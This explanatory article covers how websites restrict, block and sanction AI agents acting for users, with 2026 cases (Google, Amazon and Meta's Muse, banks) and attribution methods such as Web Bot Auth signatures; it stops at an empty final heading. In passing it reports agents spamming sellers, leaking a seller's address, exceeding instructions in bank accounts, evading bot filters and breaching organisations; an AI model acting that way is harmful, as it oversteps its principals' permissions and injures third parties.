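# How platforms limit, block and sanction the AI agents of individual users

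## What does it mean to sanction a person's AI agents?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. It opens web pages, fills in forms, sends messages and makes payments if its owner allows. People now let such agents work inside their own accounts at shops, booking sites, social networks and banks. According to *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), for most of the internet's history the account holder was also the person operating the account. Sites can no longer assume this. When an agent misbehaves, the site must decide whom to restrict and how severely. Its existing defences are a poor guide because engineers designed them to keep out bots, meaning any programs that send requests automatically, but an agent is a bot that a customer has chosen to use.

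Sanctioning an agent involves four parties. The platform is the website, app or service that receives an agent's requests and can refuse them. The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts, also called the user when the principal is an individual account holder. The provider is the company that builds or runs the agent. The delegated agent acts on the platform for a particular principal, with that principal's permission. Zhang and Xu add that the user can withdraw this permission, that the agent represents the user without becoming an owner of the account, and that it may do only what the user could do there by hand. A crawler that copies a whole site to train its owner's model is a bot but not a delegated agent.

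Alice, a hypothetical user, buys and sells second-hand camera equipment on an online marketplace with the help of five agents. Three come from Provider A: one searches the listings, one writes to sellers about price and condition, and one tracks her deliveries. Two come from Provider B: one manages the items she has for sale, and the other pays for what she decides to buy. One night the agent that writes to sellers sends near-identical messages to several hundred of them, including people who have already answered, and the sellers complain. Alice may have asked for this, or she may have typed "find me a better price" and gone to bed, but the messages look the same in both cases.

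### Three levels of action

The marketplace can refuse all agents. It can instead impose a provider-level block, which refuses every agent from Provider A, whoever is using it. Or it can impose a per-principal sanction, which restricts all of Alice's agents but no one else's.

| Level | Alice | Other users of Provider A | The sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | Loses all five; can still log in and trade by hand | Lose their agents, like everyone else | The flood stops, and so do the enquiries and orders that well-behaved agents brought |
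| Provider A's agents | Loses three and keeps the two from Provider B | Lose their agents for something Alice's agent did | The flood stops, unless Alice gives the same job to an agent from Provider B |
| Alice's agents | Faces one restriction across all five | Notice nothing | The flood stops and other people's agents keep buying |

Refusing all agents is the easiest of these to carry out, and many site owners can do it by changing one setting. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker, July 2026) announced separate controls for three uses of AI traffic at Cloudflare, a company whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. "Search" covers crawlers that build an index, "Training" covers those that gather material for models, and "Agent" covers automated visits on a person's behalf, usually in real time. A marketplace that blocked "Agent" would turn away the tool that tracks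 Alice's parcels along with the one that pestered the sellers. Cloudflare also announced that, from 15 September 2026, sites new to its network would by default refuse agents on pages that carry ads. That default applies even if nobody has misbehaved, so it is a policy about a kind of visitor, and calling it a sanction is confusing.

Provider-level blocks appeal to platforms because so few companies send most of the traffic. According to HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), OpenAI accounted for about 69% of the AI-driven traffic that the firm's bot-detection service detected in 2025, Meta for 16% and Anthropic for 11%. Blocking one company can therefore stop much of this traffic, but it also affects many users who did nothing wrong. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) relays the case of a person who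 had used Muse, Meta's agent, for several weeks to compile a daily digest of watches for sale on eBay. Then Muse stopped retrieving listings and reported that eBay had blocked it. eBay's user agreement prohibits agents that place orders without human review, but compiling the digest did not involve placing orders.

A per-principal sanction spares such bystanders, but to impose one, the marketplace must link each request to Alice, a task known as attribution. The signals that accompany an agent's request often identify the company but not the user. Lee and Becker describe a chain that runs from the site owner to the bot's company to the end user, but the request header they propose for it carries, in their example, the name "openai" and nothing about the person. The marketplace can use Alice's account to make the link when her agents log in to it, but may have no way to link an agent that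 browses without logging in.

Switching off only the agent that wrote the messages would achieve little, since Alice could give its instructions to one of her other four agents within a minute. That is the reason for applying the sanction to Alice, the principal, and so to all five agents. The marketplace could still limit the sanction to a cap on the total number of messages the five send, and let them search, sell and pay as before. A platform can therefore decide whom to restrict separately from how much to restrict them.

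### From slower requests to a ban

The marketplace has roughly six measures to choose from, here from mildest to harshest.

1. It slows the requests. Alice's agents may send, say, ten messages an hour between them, and the marketplace holds or rejects the rest. This is a rate limit, a cap on how many requests or actions the platform accepts in a given time.
2. It asks for human confirmation. The agents can still draft messages, but Alice has to approve each one before it goes out.
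3. It removes one function. The agents may search and buy but no longer write to anyone. After a payment went wrong, the marketplace might do the reverse and let them write but not pay.
4. It suspends delegated access. All five agents stop, while Alice can still log in and do everything herself.
5. It suspends the account. Alice is out too, for a set time or until she meets a condition. Her own items go off sale.
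6. It bans her. A ban has no set end, and because it applies to the person, it also covers any new account she might open.

The order is not strict. Approving three messages a day takes Alice a few seconds, but approving three hundred defeats the purpose of having an agent, and she might prefer to lose the function altogether. The largest increase in severity is from suspending delegated access to suspending the account. Without delegated access, Alice can still use the marketplace as she did before she had any agents, but an account suspension also takes away things that have nothing to do with agents, such as her sales and her standing with buyers. How severe a sanction an offence justifies is a matter of proportionality, the requirement that a restriction serve a real aim, be the mildest that works, and do more good than harm.

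The fourth measure works only if the marketplace can tell Alice from her agents inside the same account, and some agents leave little evidence that they are acting instead of her. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that take control of a browser in which the user has already logged in, or that use login cookies the user has handed over. To the marketplace, such a session looks like Alice's own. If the marketplace cannot tell them apart, it loses its most useful measure and has to either cut particular functions for both Alice and her agents or suspend the whole account.

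### Limits that manage load

Platforms can slow an agent's requests as a sanction, but they also slow requests without accusing anyone. Suppose the marketplace accepts sixty messages an hour from every account because its systems and sellers can't handle more. If Alice's agents reach that limit, their extra messages wait, but she has done nothing wrong. If the marketplace instead concludes that her agent sent spam and accepts only five messages an hour from her for two weeks, it is sanctioning her, though the same code may enforce both restrictions.

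Load limits and sanctions work differently because they are imposed for different reasons. A load limit covers everyone in the same position, needs no evidence about conduct, and can rise again when traffic falls. A sanction singles out a person on the strength of a finding, which may be wrong. A sanction imposed on someone who did nothing wrong is a false positive. A sanctioned user therefore has a claim to be told and to respond, which a user who has hit a general cap does not have in the same way. Platforms can blur this line by treating heavy use as an offence or by presenting a penalty as a technical fault. Pattison and colleagues complain of the latter when they write that platforms block and degrade agents' access, "often in secret."

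Bots made 57.5% of webpage requests on Cloudflare's network in June 2026, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*. This is the best-known figure on bot traffic, but it doesn't show how much load delegated agents cause. Cloudflare's chief executive had predicted in March that bots would not pass the halfway mark until the end of 2027. There is no standard way to count, however, and the French security group Thales dates the crossover to 2023. Cloudflare's own review of 2025 found that bots with no connection to AI made half of all requests for HTML pages at the start of 2025, seven percentage points more than people did. The bot share also depends on which traffic is counted. Across all web traffic, not only webpages, it was 35.49% in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which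 uses Cloudflare's data.

Most of these bots don't act for a user. They index pages for search engines, copy prices, check that sites are running, or collect training data. In Cloudflare's 2025 review, AI bots, excluding Google's dual-purpose crawler, averaged only 4.2% of HTML requests. Among these bots, training crawlers produced up to 32 times as much traffic as "user action" bots, which fetch a page because a person has asked a chatbot something. The gap has since narrowed. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) puts training at 49.93% of AI crawler requests in the second quarter of 2026 and user action at 2.45%, a ratio of about 20 to 1. In the third quarter the shares were 47.62% and 3.66%, or about 13 to 1. These ratios are approximate because Cloudflare has twice relabelled part of the series, and each time the training share moved but the user-action share did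 not.

Even "user action" fits Alice loosely, because much of it consists of chatbots reading pages to answer questions. HUMAN Security uses a narrower category, systems that navigate pages, complete forms and carry out transactions. These made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, after growing by 7,851% in a year from almost nothing. The bot-detection firm DataDome measured a further 41.5% rise in AI agent traffic in the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). None of these figures measures how many people use agents as Alice does. They miss some agents, because agentic browsers that imitate human behaviour routinely slip past the filters, as Osmonbekov notes. They can also overstate the number of users, because a single question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches, according to an engineer quoted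 in IBM's *The web's top user?*

They suggest that sanctioning individual users will not reduce a platform's traffic much. If the marketplace's servers are under strain, crawlers are the more likely cause, and a general limit would work better. The marketplace therefore has to justify any action against Alice by what her agent did.

### What platforms fear and what users stand to lose

Platforms still cite load among other harms, and a few careless agents may be enough to strain a small site. In Alice's case the harm is spam, which affects the sellers more than the marketplace. Researchers at HUMAN Security found related abuse in traffic from OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that people run for themselves. Some installations generated fake visits and labelled them as coming from social media.

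Fraud is harder to judge from outside. An agent that moves quickly through product pages and completes a checkout may be working for a shopper or a criminal operation, and HUMAN Security observes that the behaviour is the same in both cases. Delegation also weakens the signals that fraud teams rely on, which Zhang and Xu list among the platform's legitimate concerns. HUMAN Security sells protection against bots and so has an incentive to stress the danger, but the difficulty is real whether or not its numbers are accurate. Agents may also make payments the user did not authorise. In 2025, about 2.3% of agent traffic went to checkout pages and another 8.8% to account pages, where a misunderstanding can cost the user money and leave the seller with a disputed sale.

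Agents can also expose other people's data. Kinchlow (2026) reports in *Meta AI Shares Seller's Address* that Muse gave out a Facebook Marketplace seller's pickup address and arranged a deal. The buyer then turned up unexpectedly at the seller's home. Meta owns both Muse and the marketplace, so blocking other companies' agents would not have prevented this.

Zhang and Xu also note that agents may bypass a platform's advertising and product rankings, which costs the platform money but doesn't injure any buyer or seller. They conclude that the same technical restriction can protect people or shut out competition. The level at which a platform applies a restriction gives some indication of its purpose. A marketplace worried about spam has good reason to look for the spammer, whereas one worried about its ad revenue has reason to refuse every agent, including well-behaved ones.

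The most obvious interest users have in their agents is saving time. Pattison and colleagues, who argue for a broad right to delegate, also expect agents to give ordinary people the kind of help that the wealthy now get from brokers, lawyers and personal assistants. An agent can compare prices across sites, challenge an unfair charge, cancel a forgotten subscription or make switching services less tedious. These uses give users more power in dealing with platforms, which is one reason to be careful about letting platforms alone decide when agents have gone too far. Much of the benefit is still a forecast, and Pattison and colleagues concede that many agents acting together could collude or cause cascading failures.

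Some disabled people have a more pressing interest, because an agent may be the only workable way for someone who cannot use a mouse or follow a crowded page to shop or bank online without another person's help. This argument is based on what the tools can do, not on a count of the people who depend on them. For a user who cannot do these tasks by hand, suspending delegated access amounts to suspending the account, even though the measure looks moderate when applied to Alice, who can still log in and do everything herself.

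## What have platforms done so far when users' agents broke the rules?

Platforms restricted users' agents many times in 2026, but they seldom penalized individual users for what their own agents had done. Google came closest in February, when it suspended individual subscribers who had connected an outside agent to one of its services. The blocks in the autumn mostly applied to one company's agents or to agents in general, so they also affected many people whose agents had behaved well.

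### Google's suspension of OpenClaw users

The agent was OpenClaw, which has no language model of its own, so each user has to connect it to one from a company such as Google. Many connected it through Antigravity, Google's AI tool for programmers, whose subscribers pay a monthly fee for subsidised use of the Gemini models. A plug-in for OpenClaw made the connection using OAuth, a standard that lets people authorise a program to use their account without giving it their password. Once the user had logged in to Google and approved the request, OpenClaw could use the Gemini allowance meant for Antigravity. Google was the platform in this episode, although it also makes AI.

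According to Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* (2026), the extra traffic strained Google's systems and degraded the service. Google flagged the usage as malicious and suspended many OpenClaw users for breaking its terms. Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind said that Google had limited capacity and was putting legitimate users first.

That explanation is largely about load, but Google did not respond with a rate limit. A program that exceeds a rate limit normally receives error code 429, "too many requests", and can try again later. The OpenClaw users instead received code 403, "forbidden", with a message about a violation of the terms of service.

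Google did have a rule against what these users had done. In *Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity for Open Source CLI Users*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, one participant quoted a clause from Antigravity's additional terms that forbids "using the Service in connection with products not provided by us." The subscriber who started the thread objected that Google had advertised the plan's agent features for command-line use and had published no list of permitted programs. Participants also complained that Google had given no warning and was still charging them, and one valued the lost credits at more than $250 a month. These posts come from people with a grievance, and outsiders cannot check them against Google's records.

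One Gemini Pro subscriber in the thread said that Google cut off their access after a month of heavy use, even though they had never connected an outside tool. If that is true, it was a predictable false positive, because an OpenClaw connection also looks like heavy use to Google. But another heavy user reported no trouble, so Google probably didn't go by volume alone.

Reports differ on whether the suspensions affected other Google services. Digital Watch mentions subscribers who reported temporary disruption to Gmail and to Workspace, Google's office software. The forum posts suggest that the suspensions were narrower. One suspended user could still reach everything except Antigravity, as far as they could tell. Another, whose account held years of photographs and served as the login for many other websites, could still sign in. A support summary in the *Mass 403 ToS Bans* thread quotes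 the error message as "This service has been disabled in this account", and the support agent classed it as a block on one service. Google most likely suspended only Antigravity, and the Gmail disruptions were either rare or unrelated. Users were understandably alarmed, though, because they kept so much else in the same account.

Google offered limited reinstatement to people who had not known they were breaking the terms, according to Digital Watch, but users had trouble finding out how to get it. One support agent confirmed that a customer's billing was in order but could not lift the block, and passed the customer on to a specialist team. In *Gemini API Access Restricted*, another thread on the forum, an OpenClaw user accepted responsibility for any breach and asked whether there was any way to appeal, after waiting about two weeks for an answer to an email. A third person complained through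 Consumidor.gov, a Brazilian government site for consumer disputes. Google replied with instructions for recovering a lost login, including a video selfie, although the person had not lost it. Another forum participant advised a suspended user to open a new account.

Some people also defended the suspensions. Google charges developers by volume to connect their own software to Gemini through an API. One of these customers complained that OpenClaw traffic had caused "resources exhausted" errors on a service they paid full price for, and asked Google to ban all abusers.

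A post in the same thread, apparently written by somebody's OpenClaw agent, estimated the subsidy. Such an agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, so it uses far more text than a person typing questions. The estimate assumed 429,000 tokens (fragments of words) per step and at least four steps per task. Ten questions a day plus hourly background checks then came to about 1.2 billion tokens a month. At the API price the post gave for Gemini Flash, the cheaper model, this would cost $180, compared with a $20 subscription. The Pro model would cost $4,200. The estimate is probably too high, because it ignores the plan's usage limits and any discount for repeated text. But even a fraction of it would explain why Google could not offer agents a price it had set for people.

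That is a good reason to stop subsidising OpenClaw, but a weaker reason to suspend customers without notice. The subscriber who started the thread proposed a warning and a milder penalty, such as 24 hours of restricted access. Google could also have refused the plug-in's requests and let the same people keep using Antigravity. Refusing one plug-in may achieve little, though, because the software is open source, and Digital Watch reports that developers were already moving to modified versions. Changing the software does not get around an account suspension. Even so, a warning would have taken Google little effort, and some users would have disconnected OpenClaw after receiving one.

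Anthropic had already restricted the same kind of OAuth login, according to Digital Watch, and one participant in Google's forum said the company had begun banning people who used it with unofficial tools. Both companies had the same problem, which was that customers were using subscriptions meant for the company's own software to run agents that could use the model around the clock. Both disputes were about how customers had connected to a model, and nobody accused their agents of harming anyone on another site.

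### X's threat

X's head of product threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access to the social network. X would ban the user whichever company's agent was involved. The threat amounts to a prohibition on all unauthorised automation, and users would risk a ban even if they did not send spam or mislead anyone.

Threatening a severe penalty can make sense for a platform that catches only some of the automation it forbids, because the risk of a large loss may deter even people who expect to escape notice. But the penalty mainly hurts people who are curious or careless. Someone who tries an agent on their only account could lose their followers and years of posts, while a spammer with fifty accounts can lose one and keep using the rest. Most users who described Google's suspensions said the rest of their account was unaffected.

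### The blocks of autumn 2026

Meta launched Muse in September 2026 as a personal agent that could send emails, book travel and, with the user's authorisation, complete purchases. Amazon blocked it within days. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from the assistant entirely, citing security, privacy and transparency. Meta declined, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Amazon's site then showed Muse a pop-up saying it was not authorised there. Amazon had therefore warned Meta, but Muse's users had done nothing that Amazon could have warned them about.

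Amazon complained that Muse captured customers' login details and shopped without disclosing that it was an agent or which company ran it. Meta had said at launch that it kept these details in secure storage and that the AI never saw a password. Both statements can be true, although TechSpot sees a partial contradiction between them. Meta's design makes the model less likely to leak a password, but Meta still holds a copy of the customer's Amazon login.

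Amazon's block on Muse came about seven weeks after a US appeals court lifted an injunction that had kept Perplexity's shopping assistant out of Amazon's store. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) summarises the ruling. Amazon's position was closer to refusing every outside agent than to blocking a single provider. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes an October report in The Verge that users of xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and an agent called Instinct said they could not use Amazon either.

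Banks announced their own restrictions in October. On the 13th, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent" because of the risk to clients and to the bank. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, also quotes a spokesperson, who said that JPMorgan refuses access when it detects an outside agent trying to enter an account with a customer's banking credentials. The spokesperson added that the bank supports data sharing that the customer has authorised through open-banking providers, which pass account information from a bank to another company.

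JPMorgan's policy stops agents from using a customer's password but still lets them read account data through intermediaries such as Plaid. Muse users, for example, can link their accounts through Plaid, and Muse can then comment on their balances, transactions, investments and mortgage. An agent with the password can do whatever the customer can, including sending money away. Headlines about a bank "barring AI agents" leave out the access that remains. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) describes the measure more narrowly, as a block on some of the services through which customers share their logins.

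Hong reports that in August the German bank Scalable Capital had allowed customers to connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to analyse portfolios, set up savings plans and place trades. Customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. Platforms can also impose such limits as sanctions after an agent misbehaves, but Scalable Capital applied them to everyone from the start.

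Other American banks followed JPMorgan. Charles Schwab confirmed that it was blocking agents from customer accounts over security concerns, according to Slashdot. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* (2026) cites a report by the news site Axios that Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo were also blocking agents and rewriting their terms. Bank rules often require customers to keep control of their accounts and not share them, so a customer who gives an agent a password may be breaking those rules even if the agent makes no mistake. Axios reported that banks had found agents inside customer accounts, some of them attempting transactions, and that agents had telephoned banks. It also reported that some agents may have gone beyond their instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes.

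Delta prevented agents from booking tickets for users, but this did not necessarily stop them from looking up flights. Yelp told the news site TechCrunch that it admitted only agents that paid for its data-licensing programme, so a user could not get an agent admitted through good conduct alone.

It is harder to tell whether Cars.com and Amtrak blocked agents deliberately. Slashdot relays complaints from users whose agents had worked on these sites and then stopped, and The Verge took this as a sign that some companies might be blocking agents quietly. The sites may also have mistaken the agents for scrapers (programs that copy a site's content in bulk). Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, lists this mistake among the causes of such failures, alongside security measures and deliberate blocks. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors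 to AI agents (The Verge)*, also observes that some agents set off systems that sites built to stop scrapers and fraud.

Muse, for example, runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so its requests can reach a site from a data centre, which many anti-bot filters treat as suspicious whatever the visitor does next. An agent can also start failing on a site whose policy has not changed, because a filter has changed or more agents now arrive from the same addresses. Users cannot easily tell whether a new policy or a filter caused the failure unless the site displays an explanation, as Amazon did with its pop-up.

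The remedies differ too. If an old filter is at fault, a reliable way for agents to identify themselves might solve the problem. Meta told Hong that it was developing a protocol for this, called Poppy, with the AI customer-service company Sierra. Poppy is meant to show a business when an agent is acting for a customer and to govern how the agent gets that customer's permission. It would address Amazon's complaint about disguised agents, but Yelp would still require payment for access.

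### Security or revenue?

The companies mostly cited security as the reason for their blocks, while critics point to financial motives. Both explanations can be true, and how much each matters varies by company.

The commercial argument is that agents reduce websites' income. *The DoorDash problem*, a discussion on the forum site Tildes, uses the example of an agent ordering a sandwich through DoorDash, the food-delivery company. The customer never sees the app's adverts, loyalty offers and suggested extras, so DoorDash still delivers the sandwich but loses the income they would have brought in. Amazon has more to lose than most. Its advertising revenue was $68 billion in the previous year, about a tenth of its total revenue, according to the Forbes analysis that TechSpot summarises.

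Amazon's stated objections also went beyond security. Its spokesperson said that applications buying for customers should operate openly and should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate." Amazon could therefore turn away even an agent that fully identified itself. In late October, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was still calling shopping agents such as Muse "not great" (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*). By 25 November, Amazon and Meta were discussing an end to the block, with advertising and search among the key issues (Herrera, 2026, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*). This supports the commercial explanation but does not prove that the security concerns were a pretext, because the companies may have found those concerns easier to settle than the disagreement over money.

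Other retailers that sell to the same public and face similar fraud have let Muse in. According to Slashdot, Meta signed partnerships with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, and Shopify opened its network of storefronts to agents. So the security problems of agent shopping can be solved. The solution may depend on partnership, though, because a partnership gives the agent an agreed route into the shop, which an agent arriving unannounced with a customer's password doesn't have. The retailers' choice is therefore a stronger argument against refusing all agents than against refusing Muse as it first appeared at Amazon.

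Banks have a better security case than shops for banning outside agents, because a mistaken purchase can often be returned, while money transferred to a criminal may be gone within minutes. JPMorgan also continued to share data with outside services at customers' request, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to keep rivals away from its customers. But a ban also serves banks' commercial interests by protecting their deposits. Many customers leave savings in accounts that pay little interest, and an agent allowed to move money could transfer those savings every week to whichever bank paid the most.

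Some of the evidence for the security case concerns a different threat. Hong's article presents Dimon's remarks alongside incidents in which AI agents gained unauthorised access to a government portal for public Medicare statistics. It also cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a criminal campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records. These cases show that agents can do serious damage, but neither involved a customer sending an agent into their own account. A bank needs defences against such attacks whether or not it lets customers delegate.

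Meta responded to the blocks by arguing, in Neely's paraphrase, that a business which turns away a personal agent turns away the customer behind it. That is a fair point about lost sales, but Meta has limited outside AI on its own services. *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, notes that the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Meta's restrictions on other companies' chatbots in WhatsApp. A company's support for open access seems to depend partly on whether it owns the agent or the site.

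### Who was the target?

The table compares the episodes by cause and by the people they affected.

| Episode in 2026 | What triggered it | Who was hit | Warning and other losses | How it stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Antigravity | Use of OpenClaw through Antigravity's login | Individual subscribers | No warning, according to users; paid credits lost; scattered reports of Gmail disruption | Limited reinstatement |
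| X | Experiments with automated access | Any user who tried them | The threat served as a warning; the account itself was at stake | A threat of bans |
| Amazon and Muse | Undisclosed agent shopping with customers' logins | All Muse users; other agents also failed | Amazon asked Meta to withdraw first; shopping by hand unaffected | In talks by late November |
| JPMorgan Chase | Agents using customers' banking credentials | All customers with such agents | Authorised data sharing still allowed | In force in October |
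| Schwab, Bank of America and other banks | Agents entering customer accounts | All customers with such agents | Several banks changed their terms | In force in October |
| Delta | Agents booking tickets | All users of booking agents | Booking is the function lost | In force in October |
| Yelp | Agents that had not paid for data | Users of unlicensed agents | Access available for a fee | In force in October |
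| Cars.com and Amtrak | Unclear: a deliberate block or an anti-bot filter | Some users whose agents had worked before | Users noticed when their agents failed | Unexplained in October |

Only Google actually sanctioned particular users, but it suspended them for their choice of tool. None of the episodes in the table resembles the case of Alice, whose agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages and whose marketplace wants to stop her without affecting anyone else. Wikipedia's ban of an AI editor is a rare exception to the pattern because it dealt with a single agent.

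Part of the reason is that an agent's request often identifies the provider but not the user. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes a new "Hashed User ID", a code that stands for one user of a shared agent, so that a site can act against that user without affecting the others. The banks have a different problem. They know whose account an agent has entered, but Tom's Hardware reports that they struggle to tell whether the customer or an agent is using it, and whether an agent is following the customer's instructions.

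## How can a platform tell whose agent is acting?

A platform can target a sanction only as precisely as it can trace an agent's requests. If the marketplace Alice uses knows that unwanted messages came from Provider A but not which customer's agent sent them, it can only restrict everyone who uses Provider A or do nothing. If it also knows the account, it can restrict Alice alone. If it knows which of her five agents sent the messages, it can stop that agent immediately while it decides what to do about her.

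Agents hide the user from the server because they stand between the two, according to Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). VPNs, which route a person's traffic through another company's machines, already hid the user, but a site could refuse them and ask visitors to switch them off. Rijo reports that Cloudflare expects sites to lose that option once agents account for most traffic, though Cloudflare gives no date.

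### Internet addresses and software names

Every request comes from an IP address, a number that identifies a machine or gateway on the internet. Blocklists and rate limits have long treated each address as one accountable party. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, explain that this no longer works because internet carriers, VPNs and similar services may put hundreds or even thousands of customers behind a single address.

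Hosted agents, which run on their provider's computers, make users harder to tell apart. They send many users' requests from a small range of addresses and run on the same software and hardware, so their other technical traces look alike too. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that when Cloudflare recognises an attack, it often blocks all further requests from the same source. If the source is an agent service, the block also stops harmless requests from other customers, such as an order for a pizza.

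An IP address is also poor evidence of who is responsible. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that an agent's provider often rents its addresses from a cloud company, and that an address may carry a reputation from earlier use. A marketplace could therefore refuse an agent because of what a previous user of its address did. The people the marketplace most wants to stop can easily change addresses.

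Requests also carry a User-Agent string, a line of text that names the software and its version. Anyone can copy it. If a spammer uses Provider A's name and the marketplace blocks that name, Provider A's customers are blocked too. Even honest agents can be hard to identify by the string. Many of them operate Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, and may need to present themselves as Chromium for pages to display properly, which makes their requests resemble those of ordinary Chrome users. A platform that relies on these strings therefore mostly catches agents that identify themselves accurately.

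### How Web Bot Auth works

Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, and Major, who works at Google, propose Web Bot Auth, a protocol for signing automated requests with a signature that outsiders can't forge. In September 2026 their draft became a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It is not yet a standard, and details may change.

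The protocol uses pairs of keys. A provider keeps one key private and uses it to compute a signature, a string of characters that depends on the content of the request. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.

1. Provider A publishes its public keys at a secure web address on its own domain.
2. The agent prepares the request and signs selected parts of it with the private key.
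3. It adds three headers, which are lines of information that accompany a web request. They contain the address of the keys, a list of what the signature covers, and the signature itself.
4. The marketplace reads the address and fetches the keys. It keeps a copy, so it does not have to fetch them again for every request.
5. It selects the right key and checks the signature. The check can succeed, fail or remain undecided, for example because Provider A's server is down.
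6. If the check succeeds, the marketplace attributes the request to that address and applies its rule for the address, such as a rate limit or a block.

The signed request might look like this, with invented values and a shortened key address.

| Part of the request | What it means |
|---|---|
| `POST /messages` | The agent wants to send a message |
| `Host: marketplace.example` | The site that should receive it |
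| `Signature-Agent: sig="agents.provider-a.example"` | Where Provider A publishes its keys |
| `Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig")` | The signature covers the action, the site, the page and the line above |
| `created=1790000000; expires=1790000300` | The signature is valid for five minutes |
| `keyid="k7Qf…"` | Which of Provider A's keys to use |
| `tag="web-bot-auth"` | The purpose of the signature |
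| `Signature: sig=:Zx81…:` | The signature itself |

The draft allows a signature to cover less than the one in this example does, only the site's name and the `Signature-Agent` line. Anyone who observes such a request can reuse its signature for any other page on the site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Even the fuller signature in the example doesn't cover the body of the request, which would contain the message to the seller. To cover the body, the agent has to add and sign a digest, a short code computed from it. A site can refuse a request and ask for a more complete signature, and a marketplace that wants to use signatures as evidence for a sanction has good reason to do so.

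### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with one of Provider A's published keys signed the covered parts of the request. This protects Provider A from impostors and lets a site recognise its service after a change of servers or keys. It does not show that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised the request. The draft does not specify how to authenticate human users or define delegation, so the signature gives the marketplace no information about Alice.

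Privacy is one reason not to identify individual users in Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person would make that person easy to track, and suggest keys that represent a company or a role. Cloudflare also opposes extending the protocol to individual users, calling this "an unacceptable privacy risk". Web Bot Auth therefore lets a platform block a hosted agent only by blocking its whole provider.

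People who run their own agents are a partial exception. One example in the draft is a user, also called Alice, whose agent has an address on her own domain and works through another company's remote browser. The agent and the browser each sign the request, so a site could block the agent and still accept the browser company's other customers. The two signatures show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to forward it.

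A block on an address works only while the agent keeps using that address. Meunier and Major do not try to stop an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. Someone with a home-made agent may lose nothing by switching, whereas a large provider would risk its reputation.

The draft also provides no way to revoke a key. If a thief copies Provider A's private key, Provider A can remove the public key from its list, but sites may accept the thief's signatures until their stored copies of the list expire, which takes up to a day in the draft's example. During that time, a site could blame Provider A for what the thief does.

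Most requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major argue that a site learns nothing from its absence. The sender may be a person, or an agent whose provider has not adopted the protocol. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports DataDome's finding that Meta began signing some Muse requests around 12 October 2026, without an announcement. Few Muse requests carried a signature at the end of the month, so a site that treated unsigned Muse traffic as fake would also have turned away most of the real traffic.

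Other companies adopted signatures earlier. *The age of agents* named ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as Cloudflare's first "signed agents", a category for services that give customers remote browsers to use. According to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*, Visa and Mastercard built their systems for recognising approved shopping agents on Web Bot Auth. Shops may therefore start to expect signatures from any agent that pays by card.

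A provider-level signature can still help a platform find an individual user if the provider cooperates. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a public description that a provider could link to its keys. The description can include contact details, the expected number of requests per second, and whether the agent responds to users or crawls on its own. The marketplace could send Provider A the times of the offending messages and ask it to deal with the customer responsible. But the provider writes its own description, and the proposal does not require providers to answer complaints.

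### Accounts

If the agent logs in, the marketplace can attribute its requests to an account without the provider's help. For example, Cloudflare offers sites on its network a Hashed User ID, a code it computes from the username without storing the username itself (Lee, *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*). The code stays the same, so the marketplace can restrict the account even if its requests come from a different address every minute. Because the codes are specific to each site, a shop and a bank could not use them to match their records about Alice.

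An account code does not show whether Alice or one of her agents is acting, and the person who logs in may not be Alice. Cloudflare found that 41% of logins across its network used leaked credentials. Many of those logins may come from account owners who never changed an old password, but a correct password is still weak evidence of who is acting. Alice may also have two accounts, and proving that each account belongs to a different human is a separate problem.

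### Delegation tokens

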